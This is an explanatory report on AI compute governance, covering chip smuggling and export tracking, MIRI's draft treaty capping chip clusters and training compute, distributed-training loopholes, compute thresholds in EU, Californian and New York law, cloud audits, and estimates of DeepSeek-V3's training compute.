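The United States may soon require some of these checks. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. Negotiators are considering including it in the annual defence bill, and on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip measures for that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

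The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips and let it choose among several. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals. The choice matters because a company's statement would add little protection against a scheme like the one in the indictment, in which the defendants allegedly falsified the records of who was using the servers. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the committee's text specifies "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection fits the Super Micro allegations well.

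The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when journalists asked about it.

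NVIDIA has since introduced some tracking of its own, announcing an expansion of its export compliance programmes on 30 November 2026. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that non-American "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, will have to use NVIDIA's free Fleet Intelligence software. The software uses data from the servers and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, and it covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). That is about half a percent of the world's frontier chips. NVIDIA will also send inspectors to sites, as *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports. An international verifier would want somebody other than the seller to do the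 tracking and inspections.

Even perfect location data would not reveal whether companies are getting around the controls by using restricted chips remotely. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that American lawmakers worry Chinese companies are doing this. Because the chips stay where the register lists them, only an audit of cloud use would show who is using them.

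### What a missing chip can compute

The importance of an error in the register depends on how much computation the missing chips could perform. One H100-class chip at 40% utilisation performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so roughly 800 unrecorded chips could exceed a limit of 10^25 FLOP within a year. Exceeding 10^27 FLOP in that time would take about 79,000. A register that recorded 99.99% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips would still miss some 2,000, enough for 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. A register of that many physical goods is unlikely to be so accurate, so a count can support a ban at 10^27 FLOP far better than one at 10^25.

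The known errors are much larger than that. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If all were H100-class and ran at 40% utilization for a year, they could perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

The estimate is uncertain because it has to allow for undetected smuggling. Feldgoise says it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of the trade is hidden. For the same number of detected chips, the total would be five times as large at 90%. Converting the chips to FLOP adds more assumptions, because some are faster than an H100 and some slower. They also probably went to many buyers, who could not easily combine them for one training run. The figure of 6 × 10^27 FLOP is the amount of computation that American officials lost track of, and is not evidence that anyone performed a run of that size.

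A treaty verifier might still be able to account for these chips, which are missing from American records because their owners were not allowed to buy them. If China joined an agreement and declared them, inspectors could test and register them like any others. The owners would first have to believe that declaring the chips would not lead to confiscation or prosecution.

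## A draft treaty that gathers and caps chips

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, published the full text of a draft agreement to do so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to postpone, perhaps for decades, AI that would outdo humans at all cognitive tasks. The authors acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist. Their draft relies on chip counts about as heavily as an agreement can, and its figures are precise enough to test.

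### Limits on clusters and on training

The draft treaty defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners must keep these clusters in facilities declared to the coalition's technical body. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over any network. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building are enough to form a covered cluster.

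Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of chip types, quantities, serial numbers, locations and connections. They would update the register every 90 days. Moving chips afterwards would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

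Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100s would have to move their chips into larger facilities, but would keep ownership and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

The draft also limits training directly:

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
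| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would exceed the main one, as would between 50 and 100 other models that existed in mid-2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the limits are low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need. Critics have replied that the limits could be looser, since much larger training runs have already taken place without a catastrophe. However, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year.

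### Rules that a count can enforce

Nobody would routinely check how chips outside the declared facilities are used. The draft relies on Baker and colleagues' argument that a verifier can enforce a cap on chip ownership without checking what the chips are used for, as long as nobody has a large hidden cluster.

The argument is sound for the cap itself, but the cap prevents dangerous training only if the worst thing anyone could do with the permitted chips is tolerable. In that case, the verifier can ignore how the chips are used. Otherwise, an owner can comply with the cap and still do the harm that the negotiators wanted to prevent.

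A destroyed chip can't be used again, so an inspector has to check it only once. The inspector should test the chip before it is destroyed, because an owner could otherwise hand over a replica, like those in the Super Micro indictment, and keep the real one.

A chip that is switched off needs more attention, because someone could switch it on again. But the inspector only has to confirm that it has no power, which requires no access to code, data or weights. Staff can disconnect the supply, seal the racks and leave cameras running, much as the IAEA monitored the centrifuges that Iran had put into storage. Under the draft, if the technical body decides that its methods cannot rule out banned work on the chips at a declared facility, the owner must power them off and inspectors must continually verify that they stay off.

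Baker and colleagues suggest a temporary version, in which a verifier who suspects a violation could demand that an operator turn off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. This would stop any violation on the declared chips but not on hidden ones, and it would not show whether a violation had already happened.

Baker and colleagues assume that renting an H100 costs $2 an hour. At that price, turning off 10,000 chips would forgo $480,000 of computing a day, and turning off all 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's estimate would forgo almost $1 billion a day. The larger figure is rough because many of those chips are not H100s and rental prices change. A verifier could afford a pause at one suspicious site far more easily than a general shutdown lasting years.

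### What 16 chips can compute

The largest cluster that an owner could keep outside the declared facilities has a speed of about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. Its total output depends on how long it runs and how well the owner uses it:

| Running time | 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 8-bit, 50% utilisation | 8-bit, 100% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
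| 3 years | 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 5 years | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP |

The middle column uses the assumptions of Scher and colleagues, who call them realistic but optimistic. On those assumptions the cluster would reach the 10^24 limit after two years. The last column is a ceiling that no real training run attains. (The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full FLOP, so an owner who switches to the faster format also uses up the training limit faster.)

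The cap therefore works reasonably well against large new models. Somebody would have to use half a million dollars' worth of chips on a single run for two years to reach a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, and few developers would wait that long. But an owner willing to wait five years could still commit the violation, even at the slowest rate in the table.

No practical cap on cluster size could enforce the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring is supposed to start. The same cluster would reach that limit in 7.3 days, and even a single H100 would reach it in 117 days. The paper accepts this gap because models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless.

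The cap on chips gives much weaker protection against further training of existing models than against training from scratch. Sixteen H100s would pass the limit on further training, 10^23 FLOP, in 73 days, and their owner could start from one of the many models with released weights that were trained with far more compute. Memory would constrain the owner, since ordinary training methods need roughly 16 bytes per parameter and the cluster's 1,280 gigabytes therefore have room for a model of about 80 billion parameters. Larger models would require slower methods or adjusting only some of the weights.

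Lowering the cap would help, and the authors mention eight H100s as a possible later limit. But a tighter cap would soon bring inspectors into ordinary businesses, because the draft covers any hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming processors match 33 H100s in theoretical 8-bit speed. On that measure, about 50 gaming processors equal the present cap and about 25 would equal the lower one. A large internet café might own that many.

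Better algorithms would also weaken the cap. The authors cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To hold ability constant, the coalition would have to cut the cap from 16 H100s to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous, and the authors doubt that those could be monitored and think it would be wrong to try. They instead propose banning research that makes AI training more efficient. Inspectors cannot count research as they count chips, so the coalition would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to enforce the ban. The hardware cap would therefore depend on a ban that is much less certain to hold.

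### Training across many small sites

The calculation above assumes that each small cluster works alone, but clusters can also train a model together. In the most common form of distributed training, each site trains a complete copy of the model on a different part of the data, then the sites exchange and combine the changes to their weights. Inside a data centre, chips exchange these changes constantly over fast links. Newer algorithms let the copies train separately for much longer, often reducing the exchanges by a factor of up to 500, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), an overview of the consequences for governance. Ordinary internet connections may then be fast enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the sites in one run, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

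Large companies also train across sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that Google combined chips in several data centres to train Gemini Ultra. Google's own fast network connected those data centres, whereas two projects in 2026 used the public internet.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens with participants who could join and leave freely. They compressed their updates by a factor of more than 146 before sending them. At six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is just under half the draft's main limit and close to what one 16-chip cluster would do in a year under the draft authors' assumptions.

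The other project used weaker machines. In *Agora* (2026), Pluralis Research reports that 330 contributors, most of them with consumer processors, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The training took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Per unit of computing power, the pooled machines processed 63% as many tokens as a centralised group of H100s.

One 16-chip cluster performs about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days at 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. If a secret network achieved the same 63% efficiency, thirteen clusters, with about 210 chips costing some $6.5 million, could pass 10^24 FLOP in that time. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 1,300 clusters and more than 20,000 chips, at a cost of around $650 million. The second estimate is much less certain, because nobody has shown that the efficiency of an 8.6-billion-parameter run would carry over to a run thousands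 of times larger.

Because a small company could afford 13 sites, the cap cannot stop distributed training from exceeding the draft's main limit. For now, it still guards against the largest runs, which would need far more sites, staff and secrecy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if the methods continue to scale, outsiders might lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade. It also quotes an earlier assessment that it is "unclear to what extent low-communication training can keep up with the frontier". The evidence from 2026 fits that cautious view. Covenant-72B was large for a volunteer project, but it used less than a sixth of the computation behind DeepSeek-V3.

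MIRI has conceded that its draft dealt with this threat poorly. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the draft did forbid such networks, since chips that work together count as one cluster however slow their connection. But an evader could secretly gather thousands of chips in small groups. If inspectors found one group, the owner could deny that it was part of anything larger, and those chips would be legal on their own. Because the definition of a cluster depends partly on how chips are used, an inspector would have to know what the chips were computing, and with which other chips, to tell whether they belonged to an illegal one.

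The team's solution is a second physical limit. It built a simulator of distributed training and, based on the results, extended the definition to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This tightens the rule for chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. The A100, an older NVIDIA chip, has up to 80 gigabytes but less than a third of the H100's speed. The original rule would have allowed 50 A100s at one site, with 4,000 gigabytes in total, and the new one allows 16. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites.

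Those figures are extrapolated from smaller experiments. *Agora* also split one model among many machines so that no participant had to hold all of it, and better versions of that technique would make memory less of an obstacle. MIRI's simulator includes such splitting.

MIRI also expects informants to expose a secret network, because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites. This argument is persuasive for a frontier-scale run, but much less so for the 13 sites that could break the 10^24 limit, because a handful of trusted people could look after them.

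### Finding the clusters that nobody declares

An ownership cap still requires assurance that nobody is hiding large clusters, which in this draft means anything above 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues expect data centres of 100,000 chips to be easy to find and those of 10,000 fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, no more than some household car chargers, so satellite images and electricity records would reveal little. The coalition would have to rely on sales records, payments to owners who come forward, police stings and informants.

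The draft's timetable reflects the difficulty. The main text gives governments 120 days to gather every covered cluster. Under an appendix's schedule, they would register clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, while clusters between 16 and 100 might take until the second year. The appendix seems more realistic, but a cluster of 100 H100s needs only 117 days to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP. If its owner hid it for two years, it could perform six times that much computation.

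The paper argues that the coalition should deal with existing chips, although some critics question the effort because new ones will soon provide most of the world's computing power. Its reason is that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. This is right, given limits fixed in FLOP, because two hundred chips can break the main limit whether the world has 20 million or 200 million others.

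If intelligence agencies suspected a hidden site, any party could request an inspection, and the host country would have to give access within 24 hours of the coalition's decision. But that decision needs consensus in the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the draft takes the idea, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it. A veto would arouse suspicion, but the other side would have no chip count to confirm it. The draft also limits inspections to 20 a year in each country, too few for a search through small sites.

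### Inside the declared facilities

Moving chips into declared facilities does not reduce what they can compute. Under the authors' assumptions, 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, and 100,000 would pass it in under three.

The draft therefore requires continuous checks on use. The technical body could choose among resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, mechanisms built into the chips, and declarations of the work, which inspectors could check by rerunning parts of it. Accounting for the computation would become a daily task inside the facilities, but the draft mostly does not need it outside them.

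Physical restrictions could make that task smaller. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so inspectors could require cables that are too slow for efficient training but still permit inference. Checking a cable is much simpler than checking a computation. But the algorithms that allow training over the internet would also weaken this restriction, and a facility with thousands of chips on slow cables has far more computing power than any volunteer network.

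The agreement's burdens depend on how well these checks work. The authors want people to be able to keep using existing models, including the chatbots they already have. But they think current remote monitoring technology probably has security flaws that chip owners could exploit. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that could withstand a capable state's covert attempt to defeat them. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips would have to stay off. The first option would require a large new inspectorate with access to commercial and military secrets, and the second would prevent permitted uses as well as banned ones.

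Another objection is that the draft leaves too many chips in existence. A country that broke the agreement could start training at once, whereas without chips or factories it might need a decade or more to build them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off but are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. That optimism is hard to share fully because it depends on checks they describe as immature. The draft requires a withdrawing country to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or disable its covered clusters, but Scher and colleagues note that the penalties for leaving a treaty did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

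Other critics oppose any halt to training. They would prefer to let developers continue slowly under supervision, partly because more capable models might help researchers learn how to make AI systems safe. The authors consider this an irresponsible gamble. Supervised development would be harder to verify than a ban on all large runs, since inspectors would have to distinguish approved large runs from unapproved ones on the same chips. Under a ban, they could treat any sign of large-scale training as a violation.

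Scher and colleagues also assume that existing models are safe to run. In August 2025 they judged that running such models did not obviously seem likely to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have improved a lot since then, which weakens the assumption. If a finished model can do useful AI research, inspectors would have to check what it is working on as well as whether anyone is training a new one. The authors say it is unclear how difficult that would be.

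## Thresholds in law: cluster capacity and training compute

MIRI's draft limits both the size of clusters and the computation in training runs, and governments have already used both measures. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports on clusters above a certain speed and on models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws that use only the amount of training computation. All of these thresholds determine which companies must report to a government, publish safety plans or both, and none of them makes it illegal to build a larger cluster or train a larger model.

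### The order's two reports

The order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Companies developing a large model, or intending to, had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of safety tests.

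The order set provisional definitions, which the department could change. A large cluster was a set of machines in one data centre, connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. A large model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

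Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and about 50,000 in 8-bit. The definition didn't name a number format, so an owner with 70,000 H100s could have argued that the cluster was above or below the threshold.

Dividing one threshold by the other shows how they fit together:

time to reach the training threshold = 10^26 ÷ (cluster speed × utilisation)

| Cluster speed | H100s in 16-bit arithmetic | Time at full peak speed | Time at 40% utilisation | Cluster report due? |
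|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 per second | 100,000 | 12 days | 29 days | Yes |
| 3.2 × 10^19 per second | 32,000 | 36 days | 90 days | No |
| 10^19 per second | 10,000 | 116 days | 290 days | No |

The cluster reports would therefore have shown the government where somebody could train a 10^26-operation model within about a month. They would not have covered a developer who was willing to take three months and so needed only a third as many chips. A company could also have put 60,000 H100s in each of two data centres. Neither site would have reached the reporting threshold if measured in 16-bit operations, yet together they could pass 10^26 operations in 24 days at 40% utilisation.

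For biological models, a cluster far below the capacity threshold could train a model that reached the compute threshold of 10^23 operations. A hundred H100s have a thousandth of the capacity set by the cluster threshold, but they can perform that many operations in 29 days.

American developers had to report a large model whatever hardware they used, so these gaps mattered only if a developer failed to report. The order also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers' training runs, but the provisional definition covered only runs that used more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the size limit. Under that definition, a foreign customer could have trained on 10,000 chips for ten months without the cloud company having to report it.

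President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His own Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directs agencies to identify powerful models with a classified test of their cyberattack and defence capabilities, and uses neither cluster capacity nor training compute. Companies may choose whether to submit a model for review before release.

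### Thresholds in December 2026

| Law | Threshold | Main consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP of training | Presumption of "systemic risk", with extra safety duties | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Transparency reports and incident reports; published safety framework for the larger companies | In force since January 2026 |
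| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations, with the same revenue test | Registration, safety framework and incident reports for the larger companies | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

In the EU, a company must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* explains that the Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on other grounds, such as its number of parameters or the size of its data set.

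New York's original bill had a second test, based on the cost of the computation. The New York State Senate text set the threshold at $100 million, which developers would have calculated from average published cloud prices. At the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so the two tests would have covered nearly the same models. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought the law closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The definitions now in New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) contain a revenue test instead of the cost test.

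New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports. A week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

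A model trained with the running example's 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be above the European threshold but well below the American ones. The three laws apply regardless of how many chips a company has, so a developer that trains for long enough on 5,000 chips comes under the same rules as one with 500,000.

### How developers count training FLOP

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow any method of estimating training compute and describe two. The hardware-based method uses the equation that links chips to total FLOP. The architecture-based method counts operations from the model's design, for example with the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

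In the annex, the European Commission applies the first method to a language model whose developer had published a total of 370,000 H100-hours. Assuming 50% utilisation, it gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30%, the bottom of Epoch AI's typical range, the same chip-hours would give 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by measuring utilisation or cross-checking with the second method, but an outsider who knows only the chip-hours cannot.

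Developers also have to decide which computation belongs to the model. The guidelines tell them to include, as a general rule, everything that contributed to its capabilities:

| Included | Not required |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including the samples the developer threw away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
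| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merged into this one | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs this one learned to imitate |
| | Failed experiments, and research that only taught the staff something |
| | Auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

The last exclusion can make the legal total smaller than the number of operations the chips performed. Training software often discards intermediate results to free memory and recalculates them later. If it recalculates all of them, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. A perfect meter on every chip would then correctly record about a third more FLOP than the developer, also correctly, has to declare.

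The exclusions for experiments and parent models can make a much larger difference. Denain and Wu's estimates suggest that final training runs use less than half of a developer's research computing. A verifier who measured everything a company's chips had done would therefore still need the company's records to know which jobs went into which model.

SB 53 is less detailed. Its compute count, in the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other "material modifications", but the definition doesn't mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP for training and another 10^25 to generate private data for it. The European total is 1.05 × 10^26, but a narrow reading of the Californian text excludes the data generation, which leaves the model just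 under the threshold.

Under the European guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's finished model generally takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that is 10^25 FLOP. The original developer may not have published the training total, so the guidelines also give fallback thresholds for companies that cannot be expected to know or estimate it.

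### Self-reported totals

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU and the American order both relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves. Neither created an independent technical way to check that a figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. The laws of California and New York don't create one either.

The European rules at least require developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, and to give an estimate that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. That margin matters near the threshold, where a developer who honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP might have used 1.04 × 10^25, but not for a model that took 10^26.

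California's law requires the transparency report for a new model to give its release date, languages, intended uses and several other details, but not its training computation. A developer works out privately whether it has crossed 10^26 operations and publishes the report if it has. The revenue test is easier for outsiders to check, because accountants audit the revenue of most large companies.

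The legislature seems to have noticed the problem. SB 53 orders California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to aim for ones "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to disclose their practices while giving government bodies the power to verify what they say, and treats the choice of which companies to cover as still open. In November 2026 the state went further and recommended mandatory independent verification during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Those recommendations are not yet law, but an auditor with that access could also check the training total.

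Self-reporting is a smaller weakness in laws like these than it sounds. The companies with the largest models are well known and mostly exceed the thresholds by a wide margin. Reporting a false figure would save them some paperwork but risk a fine and a scandal. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A treaty that banned runs above 10^26 FLOP would give a developer, or the government behind it, far more reason to lie, so the same records would be much weaker evidence.

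Chips could in principle count operations themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that H100s already have counters that track operations, memory access and power use. But engineers designed these counters for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware (its built-in software) may be able to alter their readings.

### Auditing the cloud provider

Many developers rent their chips, so their cloud providers have a second set of records. In the twice-yearly audits that Avellar and Grunewald propose, the provider would apply the FLOP equation to each of a customer's jobs, using any measurements it has of utilisation or power. It would then add up the results, check that the jobs account for all the chip-hours it billed, and send the total to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor.

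The proposal is meant for a cap on how much computation foreign cloud companies may sell to non-American customers. Only the total matters for such a cap. For a training threshold, the total gives only an upper limit on training compute, because the customer may have used most of its FLOP for inference. If the figures are right, a total below 10^26 FLOP shows that the customer did not complete a 10^26 FLOP run with that provider in that half-year. If the total is higher, the auditor has reason to ask questions.

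The figures depend heavily on the default that providers would use when they can't measure utilisation. With a default of 40%, a provider would estimate that an H100 customer had reached 10^26 FLOP after 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million at $2 an hour. A customer who achieves 50% utilisation would by then have performed 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. If that customer trains in 8-bit arithmetic and the provider has assumed the 16-bit peak, the true figure is 2.5 × 10^26. The provider couldn't detect this from billing records, which show how long a chip was rented but not which number format the software used. A cautious regulator could set the default at 100% of the 8-bit peak, but this would flag customers after only 14 million chip-hours, when most of them would be far below the threshold.

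Customers who split a training run between providers are a harder problem. Three providers could each report 4 × 10^25 FLOP for a developer whose model took 1.2 × 10^26. The developer wouldn't need the distributed training methods that small hidden clusters depend on. It could train with one provider for two months, then copy the unfinished model to the next and continue training there. The European and Californian rules both count the whole run, but no single provider would have seen all of it.

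Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Egan and Heim propose that providers track each customer's chip-hours, without looking at code or data, and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold. With a warning at a quarter of the threshold, a customer would need at least five providers to pass 10^26 unnoticed. Both ideas work only if providers can tell that several accounts belong to the same customer, which a developer could try to hide by renting through subsidiaries or shell companies.

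Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive, and would limit them to heavy users in high-risk countries. The audits also have a weak legal basis. As of July 2026, American export rules did not directly cover the use of chips through the cloud, though the bureau could attach conditions to a chip export licence. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give the bureau wider powers.

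The scheme would not cover a developer that trains on its own chips. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips and runs them in its own data centres, so no outside provider has a bill to compare with Google's declared total.

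## DeepSeek: inferring training runs from a chip estimate

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company based in Hangzhou, released a model called DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and stated how many chips and chip-hours the training had taken. The company runs most of its own data centres, so there are no cloud provider's bills to check these figures against. A month after the release, outside analysts estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 24 times as many chips. Commentators contrasted the two chip counts, although the first covers a single training run and the second covers all the chips available to the company.

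### The declared run

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that V3 was trained on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China, with the same computing speed but slower links between chips. Pre-training, the main run over general text, took 2,664,000 chip-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000 and the final adjustments 5,000, for a total of 2,788,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost is $5.6 million, which is the origin of the claim that V3 cost $6 million. DeepSeek stated that this figure leaves out earlier research and experiments.

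Anyone can check the declared run against the model's size. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a part of the model, here 37 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

At their full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in the declared pre-training hours. The implied utilisation is 35%, an ordinary figure for a large run. (DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and against that faster peak the figure is about 17%.)

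*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports a measured utilisation of 38.9% or 43.7%, depending on how it counts attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. The rule of six operations leaves that step out, which probably explains most of the gap between its estimate and these figures. On the paper's two counts, pre-training took 3.7 or 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Even for this unusually well-documented run, the total varies by a quarter across the three counting conventions, including the rule of six.

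An outsider with less information would make a worse estimate. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for training on H800s, so the declared hours would imply 1.4 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who had the model file but overlooked that the model is a mixture of experts might multiply by all 671 billion parameters and get 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The declared chip-hours rule out that figure, because the chips would have had to run at six times their peak speed.

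The declared figures also agree with each other. The engineers reported a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day, at which 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, and 2,048 chips running for 54 days give almost exactly the declared chip-hours. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because DeepSeek may well have calculated the total from the speed instead of reading it from a log. The company states that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and 14.8 times that is exactly the declared total of 2,664,000.

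DeepSeek is the only source for all of these numbers except the model's size, which anyone can confirm from the published weights. The published figures could be just as consistent with each other if DeepSeek had actually used twice as many tokens and chips as it reported.

### The disputed holding

The larger number comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 NVIDIA Hopper chips. That total includes about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which leaves some 30,000 H20s, a slower model that NVIDIA designed to comply with tighter export rules. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of. The chips are spread across several locations, and the two firms use them for trading, inference, training and research.

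Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, gave a simpler version on television, saying that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. heise online's *DeepSeek* suggests that he may have confused the H100 with the whole Hopper family. An H20 has only about 15% of an H100's 16-bit speed, so 20,000 fast chips and 30,000 H20s together match about 24,500 H100s, roughly half of Wang's figure. The true figure in early 2025 may have been lower still, because Patel and colleagues describe many more H20s as on order.

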